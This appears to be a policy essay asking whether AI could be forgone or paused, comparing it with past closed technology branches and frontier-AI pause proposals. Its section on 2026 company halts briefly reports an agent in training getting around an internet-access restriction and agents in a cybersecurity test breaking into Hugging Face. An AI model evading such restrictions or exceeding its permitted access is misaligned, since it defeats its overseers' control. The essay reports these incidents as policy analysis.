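Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products. Researchers can improve a model in months, but organisations, laws and habits change more slowly. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

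Computing spread in much the same way. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the resulting surge in productivity followed about 50 years later. Baily and colleagues add that part of today's growth comes from earlier digital technology, including machine learning. If those gains are fading, generative AI may only keep growth at its current rate.

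AI's lack of measurable effects on productivity fits this view well, but the speed of its adoption fits less well. The share of American firms using AI rose by more than seven percentage points in 11 months. Firms can start using a chatbot without buying machinery or rebuilding anything, so the early stages of adoption may go faster than they did for electricity, even if reorganisation takes as long.

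If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, steam and electricity are good precedents for AI. People would be unlikely to give it up once many industries depended on it, but that dependence would build slowly. Governments would have years in which they could restrict it without giving up much.

### A technology that also speeds up invention

AI would be harder to compare with steam if it also made research more productive. Baily and colleagues describe several ways generative AI might do so. It can fill in the missing parts of a blurred telescope image, and it can detect attitudes in large collections of text. Researchers can also use it to build "digital twins", simulations of a material, machine or patient that replace some physical experiments.

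Scientists use AI heavily. In early 2025 they made up 0.9% of American workers but accounted for an estimated 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude models, though tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words such as "research" in calls with investors, which shows interest more than results.

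Baily and colleagues also point to a rise of about 50% in American AI patents from 2018, shortly after Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most generative models. The timing weakens their argument, because a patent usually takes about two years to grant, so inventors must have applied for many of these before the Transformer existed.

Direct evidence that AI speeds up research was scarce when Baily and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper. Early drafts of their paper cited a study in which AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials, but the study author's university later questioned the work. Baily and colleagues also discuss The AI Scientist, a system whose developers said it could write a research paper for about $15. Independent evaluators found that coding errors had caused 42% of its experiments to fail. Research systems have improved a great deal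 since then, so that failure rate is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026.

The loss from refusing such a technology grows over time. If an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and 2.5% with it, then after 25 years it would be 13% larger with AI, not much more than the 10% gain in the light bulb example. After 100 years, it would be 63% larger. Forgoing the technology for good would therefore lose far more than pausing it for a generation.

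### A replacement for labour in general

No earlier technology could do nearly every job that people do. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what would happen if AI could. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the paper before they helped to found Mechanize. They define growth as "explosive" if world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. At 30% a year, output would grow tenfold in just under nine years, compared with 116 years at 2%.

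Their main argument is that a shortage of workers normally limits growth. Companies can build more machines but cannot build more people to run them. If AI could do people's work, investment would expand the workforce as well as the stock of machines. In their simplest model, which assumes no other technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of its output that the economy saves and invests. Using 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

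Even partial automation could greatly increase output. If AI did 90% of all tasks at almost no cost, everyone could work on the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks would get ten times as much labour. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, output would rise tenfold. In the model's more flexible version, it would rise a hundredfold. Both figures assume practically unlimited computing power, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

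They think there is roughly an even chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, but they warn against much confidence in that estimate because it depends on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth from AI. They call the record of regulating technologies able to raise output tenfold "sparse", because people have developed hardly any. The closest comparisons they find are the farming methods of the Neolithic Revolution and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. They also describe Britain's failure to stop its textile machinery from spreading abroad.

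Erdil and Besiroglu's remark about the sparse record is more convincing than their use of the British case, because Britain was using its machines and trying to keep them from other countries. They also say they know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay earlier leaps in production. But hardly anyone tried to stop those leaps worldwide, so we would not expect to find such evidence whether or not regulation could have stopped them.

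In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu listed uncertainty about regulation among their reasons for caution. Two years later, they wrote in an essay with Barnett that humans seemed incapable of forgoing a technology with overwhelming advantages, although the historical record was still as sparse as it had been in 2023.

### Does belonging to the class make AI impossible to refuse?

The case against refusing AI is often that nobody has ever forgone a general-purpose technology, AI is one, and so nobody will forgo AI. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if earlier technologies survived for reasons that also apply to AI. The economic argument includes two such reasons, competition and the lack of good substitutes.

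Bekar and colleagues say that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, but an AI system that can do a person's job has an obvious substitute in that person. At present the person is often nearly as good. If nine in ten firms have seen no effect on productivity, most could stop using AI and produce about as much as before. Forgoing AI would become a large loss if it did the same work far more cheaply than people, or did work that no person could do.

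Competition between countries would probably be stronger than it was for earlier technologies. A country growing at 2% a year would soon be far behind a rival growing at 30%, and the rival could use its wealth to buy weapons. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect governments to treat AI more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, coordinating to some extent but often failing. AI also lacks most features of the technologies that states have dropped, such as having a single use and earning nothing until finished.

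If AI could replace labour generally, however, its possible harms would also exceed those of earlier technologies. In an invented example, a technology is used in 40 sectors, and the best substitute is worth 5 a year in each. If the technology is worth 50 a year in each sector instead of 10, giving it up costs 1,800 a year instead of 200. If, at the higher value, using it also brings a 10% chance each year of a disaster costing 20,000, the expected damage is 2,000 a year, so society would be 200 a year better off without it. With a 5% chance, the expected damage falls to 1,000 a year, and giving the technology up would leave society 800 a year worse off.

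We cannot get the right figures for AI from the history of steam or electricity. A bursting boiler could kill the people near it, but nobody thought it might endanger the whole world, so governments had no comparable reason to act together. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that large, visible AI failures could frighten people into restricting the technology. The earlier cases do not show whether bigger gains or bigger dangers would matter more in a decision to forgo AI.

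### From today's models to systems nobody has built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Baily and colleagues say that generative AI can qualify as a general-purpose technology long before anyone builds AGI. By the same reasoning, the success of today's models does not show that AGI would be affordable or widely used. Baily and colleagues observe that turning lead into gold is technically possible but far too expensive to be worthwhile.

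Of the evidence Erdil and Besiroglu present, their evidence of improvement applies best to advanced AI. If algorithms and chips continue to get cheaper, developers will be able to build more capable systems for the same money. But these trends don't show how much computation a general replacement for workers would need, and the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use differ by a factor of ten.

Adoption figures for today's AI may be a poor guide to how fast more advanced AI would spread. Firms now have to decide which parts of a job to give to AI, check its output and rearrange the rest of the work. A system that could do a whole job might fit into a firm much as a new employee does, and so spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that somebody would still have to test the system, take legal responsibility for its mistakes and persuade customers to trust it. Physical jobs would also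 require robots, and building robots takes longer than copying software.

Advanced AI could also change who makes the complementary inventions. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, progress is slow partly because a developer relies on thousands of users to invent applications. If an AI system could invent the applications itself, the developer would depend less on those users. This is speculative, but such a system would remove one of the main reasons earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread.

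AI that could replace workers generally is therefore best described as a candidate general-purpose technology, even if the models now in use already belong to the class. People can still decline to build it without giving up anything they have. But it is in a stronger position than most candidates because AI companies can use the revenue from today's models to develop the next ones. Hydrogen fuel cells never sold well enough to fund the development of much better ones.

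## Has one branch of a general-purpose technology been closed while the rest went on?

Governments have closed several branches of general-purpose technologies for decades while the rest of each technology kept growing. A branch is one line of development or use within a wider technology, such as supersonic passenger flight within aviation.

Closing one branch of a technology sacrifices much less than giving up the whole technology. In the earlier example of a technology used in 40 sectors, giving it up everywhere loses 200 a year, while giving it up in one sector loses 5. Users in the other 39 have little reason to object, and may welcome the closure if it protects them. According to a timeline in The Nation, General Motors agreed in 1970 to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to head off a law restricting the internal combustion engine.

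Closed branches are also easier to find in the historical record, because the technologies they belong to spread anyway. But leaded petrol, supersonic flight, human cloning and civil nuclear explosions are well known because people restricted them. These cases can therefore help us study why closures last, but not estimate how often attempts at closure fail.

### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 to raise its octane rating, which lets an engine compress the fuel harder without knocking. Five workers at an American refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, but by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

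The US Environmental Protection Agency removed it gradually. EPA (1996) and Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, give the main steps:

- In 1973 the agency set its first limits, when a gallon of petrol contained 2 to 3 grams of lead.
- From 1975 new cars had catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum inside them, so these cars needed unleaded petrol.
- In July 1985 the agency cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5, and in January 1986 to 0.1.
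- In January 1996 a ban on selling leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect. It had already fallen to 0.6% of sales.

Inspectors could test a fuel sample for lead, and filling stations fitted unleaded pumps with narrower nozzles. Some drivers still put leaded petrol, which was cheaper, into cars built for unleaded.

In 2002, 117 countries were still using leaded petrol. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then ran a campaign with governments and companies to end its use, offering technical advice and helping to pay for better refineries. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, though the agency was describing its own campaign's success. Some producers of the lead additive resisted, and one, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign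 officials to keep buying it.

Drivers gave up very little, because refiners could raise octane without lead. A government study found that the benefits of reducing lead exceeded the costs by $700 million in 1985, mostly from lower medical and car maintenance bills, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*.

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel because they have no equally convenient substitute. In October 2023, the US government formally determined that their lead emissions endanger public health (National Academies, *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, 2026). But airports must keep offering leaded fuel until safe alternatives are widely available, according to a Federal Aviation Administration announcement (FAA, 2026). The target for replacing it is 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's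 *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* reports that none of the three candidate fuels matches every property of the leaded one. Some aircraft may need new pistons or even a new engine.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people along its whole route hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance by producing eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. It received more than 12,000 calls, most of them complaints. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* Campaigners used the results to make their case, economists doubted that a supersonic airliner would pay for itself, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding the American one.

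In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States without special authorisation. It wanted to protect people from sonic booms, and it allowed for the possibility that later aircraft could fly that fast without producing a boom on the ground. The ban was easy to enforce because radar can measure an aircraft's speed and thousands of people would hear a violation. Military aircraft could still fly faster than sound, and some other countries also restricted sonic booms from civil aircraft.

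Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The American ban on supersonic flight over land kept it mostly to ocean routes. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, and they retired it in 2003. The ban shrank the market for such aircraft, but high fuel and maintenance costs would have been a problem on any route. The Soviet Union flew passengers over its own territory in its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, but stopped after seven months because the aircraft was unreliable and expensive. Travellers could take slower jets at a much lower fare.

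The American ban has lasted more than 50 years, well past the threshold for a durable slowing, but the government is now reversing it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026, and it took comments until 17 August. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would set deadlines for the change. The 1973 rule remains in force until the agency replaces it, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that special authorisations are available only for research and testing.

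The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes limiting the boom instead of the speed. The pressure change at the ground could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times the limit. An aircraft could meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock wave can bend back upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this effect in February 2025.

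In still air, the technique works only up to about Mach 1.15, while Concorde flew at Mach 2. The proposal would therefore reopen only the slow end of supersonic flight over land. The FAA also still has to write rules on take-off and landing noise before it can certify a new airliner.

### Human cloning and inherited gene editing

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the genetic material of an adult cell into an egg. Many governments soon banned the use of this method to produce a child. Britain did so in 2001, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling on its members to prohibit human cloning. The United States has no federal ban, but some states prohibit it, and the Food and Drug Administration says that nobody may try without its permission. As far as anyone can verify, nobody has cloned a person. Companies still clone pets and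 livestock, and researchers have cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells.

Governments have drawn a similar line within gene editing. Doctors may edit a sick patient's cells, because the patient's children do not inherit the change. Editing an embryo that will become a baby passes the change to later generations, and 70 countries prohibit it by law, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026).

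In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Other scientists condemned the work, partly because the editing method could cause large unintended changes to DNA. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He has since been released.

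The authorities caught He Jiankui because he publicised what he had done. A secret case could have gone unnoticed, because the laboratory work looks like permitted embryo research until somebody starts a pregnancy, and an edited child would be hard to recognise without comparing their DNA with their parents'. To prevent such cases, governments depend mainly on licensing clinics and on doctors' fear of losing their careers.

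Most families have a good alternative to embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and implant a healthy one. He Jiankui's patients also had an alternative, since clinics already knew how to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child.

The restriction on gene editing is under more pressure than it was in 2018. Hunt describes two new studies that edited human embryos with unprecedented precision using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Other scientists warned that significant obstacles remain. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and wants to persuade the world to reconsider the restriction. Preventive, in San Francisco,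 is doing similar work.

### Does a generation without cloning prove anything?

Barnett and colleagues give little weight to the one generation that has passed without human cloning, because the competitive advantages of cloning would take "many decades, if not centuries" to appear. They are right about competition between countries. If a government had begun cloning its best scientists in 2000, the oldest clones would now be 26 and starting their careers. No country has yet fallen behind a rival by abstaining, so none has had to decide whether to keep abstaining at a serious disadvantage. Grace cites human cloning and genetic modification as economically valuable technologies that would make countries more competitive, yet which countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. But that advantage is too distant to have tempted governments much so far.

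But some benefits of human cloning would have come sooner. Some infertile people would have wanted a cloned child right away, and clinics could have charged them for it, as companies that clone pets do. Barnett and colleagues do not explain why this market never appeared. Laws, public disgust and danger are all part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few doctors or parents would accept such odds with a child.

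Nobody has had a safe way to clone a person, so cloning may never have been available to forgo. That danger weakens it as a counterexample, for a different reason from the one Barnett and colleagues give. The bans may have discouraged scientists from developing a safe method, but nobody knows whether the scientists would have succeeded. Inherited gene editing could become a better test. If it becomes safe, some families will benefit within a year, so governments that forgo it will have to refuse something people want now.

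### Nuclear explosions for civil engineering

From 1957 the American government studied the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. In 1962 a 104-kiloton test in Nevada made a crater almost 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Later tests released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it. The American programme ended in the 1970s after 27 tests. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 civil explosions between 1965 and 1988, including one that created a reservoir and several that sealed burning gas wells. AI Impacts lists such explosions among the cases it has not investigated.

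Treaties closed the branch in stages. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions above ground and underground ones that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it difficult to dig a canal legally with nuclear explosives. In 1976 the two superpowers agreed to limit each civil explosion to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Nobody is known to have carried out a civil nuclear explosion since 1988.

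Inspectors could not reliably distinguish a civil nuclear explosion from a weapons test, because the same device could serve either purpose. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as peaceful. China wanted the 1996 test-ban treaty to exempt civil explosions, but other governments feared that countries would use the exemption to hide weapons tests. Governments could monitor a ban on all nuclear explosions, because seismometers around the world detect the shaking they cause. The ban did not affect nuclear power stations, since reactors are easy to distinguish from bombs.

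Engineers could use excavators and ordinary explosives instead of nuclear ones. Supporters of nuclear digging had promised a cheap new canal across Central America, but an American commission concluded in 1970 that nobody had shown the method to be feasible. Treaties and poor results both helped end civil nuclear explosions, and their effects are hard to separate.

### What made a branch separable

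| Branch | Main substitute | What inspectors could check | Advantage given up | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars | Unleaded petrol | Lead in a fuel sample | Small | Closed worldwide |
| Civil supersonic flight over the US | Slower jets | Speed and sonic booms | Much shorter journeys, at high cost | Closed; repeal proposed |
| Human cloning | IVF, donated eggs or sperm | Clinics, and births if somebody reports them | Slow for countries, quick for some families | No verified births |
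| Inherited gene editing | Testing embryos | Clinics, and births if somebody reports them | Potentially large for some families | Three known births; companies seek change |
| Civil nuclear explosions | Excavators and ordinary explosives | Seismic signals | Uncertain | None known since 1988 |

The substitute for a closed branch usually came from the same wider technology. Refiners sold unleaded petrol, airlines flew slower jets and fertility clinics tested embryos, so these businesses could often keep their customers. Leaded aviation fuel is still used because its replacement does not yet suit every aircraft.

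The easiest boundaries to enforce depended on something observable, such as the lead in a fuel or the speed of an aircraft. Governments could not police the purpose of a nuclear explosion, so they drew a wider boundary they could monitor. Cloning and heritable gene editing have a clear legal boundary, the start of a pregnancy, but it is harder to check.

The wider technology also had to work without the branch. Engines ran well on unleaded petrol, and doctors could edit patients' cells without creating edited babies. Biologists likewise postponed two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in 1974 while continuing other research.

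A limit on frontier AI might stop people from developing the most capable version of the technology for any use, which none of these closures did. Lead was a cheap way to improve fuel, not the basis of the best engines. Governments that gave up civil nuclear explosions kept far more powerful nuclear weapons, and researchers kept improving the gene editors that they were not allowed to use to make gene-edited babies.

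Supersonic flight comes closest, because Concorde was the fastest airliner in regular service. But the jumbo jets of the time carried several times as many passengers, and the American rule restricted only where airliners could fly at full speed. Companies could still build faster ones. Airlines may still fly faster than sound over the oceans, but none has done so since Concorde retired.

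## Would pausing frontier AI mean forgoing machine learning?

Most of the pauses proposed for frontier AI would stop companies from training more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. The American ban on supersonic flight over land similarly left ordinary aviation alone. The proposals vary widely, from one that would stop nothing for now to one that might last for decades.

### What each proposal would stop

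In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed. The proposed limit was vague, because nobody can measure how powerful a system is before training it. Later proposals instead limit computation, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes.

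In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives an example policy that would limit training a model to 10²⁶ FLOP and running it to 10 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁶ operations a second). He wants the speed limit because people cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do. The US government would first ask companies to stop exceeding the training limit, then license large training runs, and then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. When Aguirre wrote, one of the best consumer graphics cards ran at about a thirtieth of the speed limit, so most computer owners would not have noticed the restriction.

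A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 100 times lower than Aguirre's, and research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, but smaller ones would not. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

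The draft shows what a prohibition on superintelligence could look like in practice. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for such a prohibition.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Reece (2026) quotes their view that society may need "the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

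Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that "progress will still seem fast". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He would keep restrictions on chip sales to China in the meantime.

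| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Existing systems and weaker new ones | After six months or more |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP and running above 10 petaFLOP/s | Smaller models and research | When developers can show that stronger systems are safe |
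| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, narrow AI and smaller training runs | When the main dangers are under control, perhaps after decades |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | All current development | No end date, because it asks only for tools |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Improvement too fast for safety work to keep up | Training and technical progress at a slower pace | No fixed date; he hopes to gain a year or two |

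None of the five would make people give up machine learning. The draft treaty comes closest to forgoing a technology, because it would apply worldwide and might last more than a generation. If it lasted that long, it would be a durable slowing of one branch of machine learning, general-purpose models. If governments never lifted it, they would have forgone advanced AI, which is still only a candidate general-purpose technology.

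In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law. He also criticised Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful companies can make the risks very small.

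Neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted any of these proposals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

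### What AI companies paused in 2026

Companies halted some of their own work in 2026, mostly in response to security failures. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three halts followed, and two involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

- **OpenAI, August.** On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.
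- **Anthropic, August.** On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models.
- **OpenAI, September.** On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September OpenAI had stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards, which is a condition and not a date.

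These halts show that a company can interrupt expensive training without a law or an international agreement, and OpenAI's restart on 28 August shows that the interruption can be temporary. But a rival can gain little in two weeks, so the August halts are weak evidence that a company would hold back for years. Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart. They stopped to repair their own security, much as an airline grounds its aircraft after an accident, not because they had decided against building something.

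Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI's leaders that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

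Governments have also interrupted the use of finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those restrictions disrupted customers more than most proposed pauses would, because they took away models people were already using.

### What people would keep, and what they would miss

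Whether a pause would mean forgoing machine learning depends on how useful today's models are. Aguirre thinks people have barely begun to exploit them. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who argued that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Webb's view is an opinion, but it fits the evidence that few ordinary firms have reorganised their work around AI.

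Many specialised systems also need little computation. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Developers could still build such systems under either limit. They could also combine several specialised models with a general one, which Aguirre thinks would be easier to understand and supervise than a single enormous model.

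The draft treaty would restrict the replacement of existing models more than their use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit. People could continue to run it, but nobody could train another model with that much computation. Developers would have to train replacements for ageing models with less computation, using only approved methods.

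During a pause, even the use of existing models would depend on governments trusting each other's inspections. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that if monitoring failed, states might as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let rivals verify that they were off. Barnett helped write the draft treaty and is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. People would then lose today's models too, and the pause would come much closer to forgoing the technology.

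A harder objection is that machine learning's generality comes largely from the frontier. AlphaFold has one purpose, while people use the largest language models to write, program, translate and analyse data. Developers also build many smaller models by adapting larger ones or training on their output. If the largest models stopped improving, inventors in other industries would have less to build on, and machine learning could lose one of the marks of a general-purpose technology. Aguirre would reduce this risk by allowing research to continue. Scher and colleagues would accept more of the risk because they think research would eventually make the limit ineffective.

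How much people would lose from a pause depends on how much better the missing models would have been. In the earlier invented example, with 40 sectors and substitutes worth 5 a year in each, people lose 1,800 a year by giving up a technology worth 50 a year in each sector. Suppose 50 is the value of an improved version, and a pause lets people keep the present one, worth 10. They would then lose 40 a year in each sector, or 1,600 in total. If the improved version were worth only 12, they would lose 80 a year from the pause and 280 from giving up the technology entirely.

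Being able to keep today's models during a pause is most reassuring to people who expect modest progress. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy should think that a permanent pause would give up nearly as much as abandoning machine learning. These figures leave out any harm that improved models would do, which is the reason for pausing.

### Could a pause become permanent?

A pause with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, while a pause with conditions continues until somebody decides that they have been met. The 2023 letter named a minimum of six months, but the draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions when:

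- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend;
- experts agree that their methods will work on superintelligence;
- governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed.

World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Experts might disagree for decades about whether a method would work on a system nobody had built. The United States and China would initially govern the agreement together, so either could probably block changes. People who had organised their work around the restrictions might also want to keep them.

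Some past restrictions on technology were brief, and others have lasted decades. Biologists ended their moratorium on recombinant DNA research within months, while the American ban on supersonic flight over land has outlasted Concorde. An expiry date, or a fixed timetable for reviewing the evidence, would make a pause on frontier AI less likely to become permanent by accident.

Aguirre thinks waiting is the safer mistake, because people can build superhuman AI later but may be unable to undo it. That is true for humanity as a whole, but if advanced AI sped up medicine as much as Amodei expects, even a temporary delay would mean that some people alive today die who could have been saved. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

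A pause meant to be long could also collapse early. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence first.

### How a fixed limit erodes

A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year would therefore achieve what takes 3 × 10²⁴ today. Researchers call this larger figure effective computation. After t years, the same limit allows 3ᵗ times as much of it:

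| Years | Effective computation under a fixed limit | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10 | 59,049 times | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

After about four years and two months, a training run at the draft treaty's limit would achieve as much as one at Aguirre's limit does today. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the limit until it reached 10²² FLOP, the size below which the draft treaty originally required no approval.

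They would also have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about two years to complete 10²⁴ operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same sixteen chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days after five years. Chips are improving too, so the same money would buy a faster cluster.

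The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Peter Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the hundredfold gap between the two proposed limits would disappear in less than 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the Transformer design cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

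For this reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a government can monitor chips more easily than ideas, and AI systems may soon do more of the research. Aguirre would instead let an international agency lower the limit as methods improve, which would protect ordinary researchers but require repeated political decisions.

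A fixed limit on training computation would slow frontier AI but not stop it, because better methods would gradually erode the limit. Without a limit, training computation grows 4.4-fold a year and better methods multiply that by three, so effective computation grows about 13-fold a year, or roughly 400,000-fold in five years. If training computation were held at its starting level, the five-year growth would be 243-fold. Better methods might also arrive more slowly under a limit, since researchers currently use very large training runs to test their ideas.

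### The value of waiting

Economists have studied when slowing a technology is worthwhile even if it turns out to be safe. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad for society, when nobody knows which. People can learn by doing, which means using more of the technology and seeing what happens, or by waiting while they study what they already have. Learning by doing is risky because nobody in the model can scale the technology back down, while waiting delays any benefits.

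An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a technology will bring a gain of 10 a year and a 20% chance that it will do 30 of damage a year. The decision covers two years:

1. If society adopts it at once, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 a year. Over two years that makes 4.
2. If society waits a year and learns the truth, it adopts the technology only if it is good. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10, or 8, all of it in the second year.
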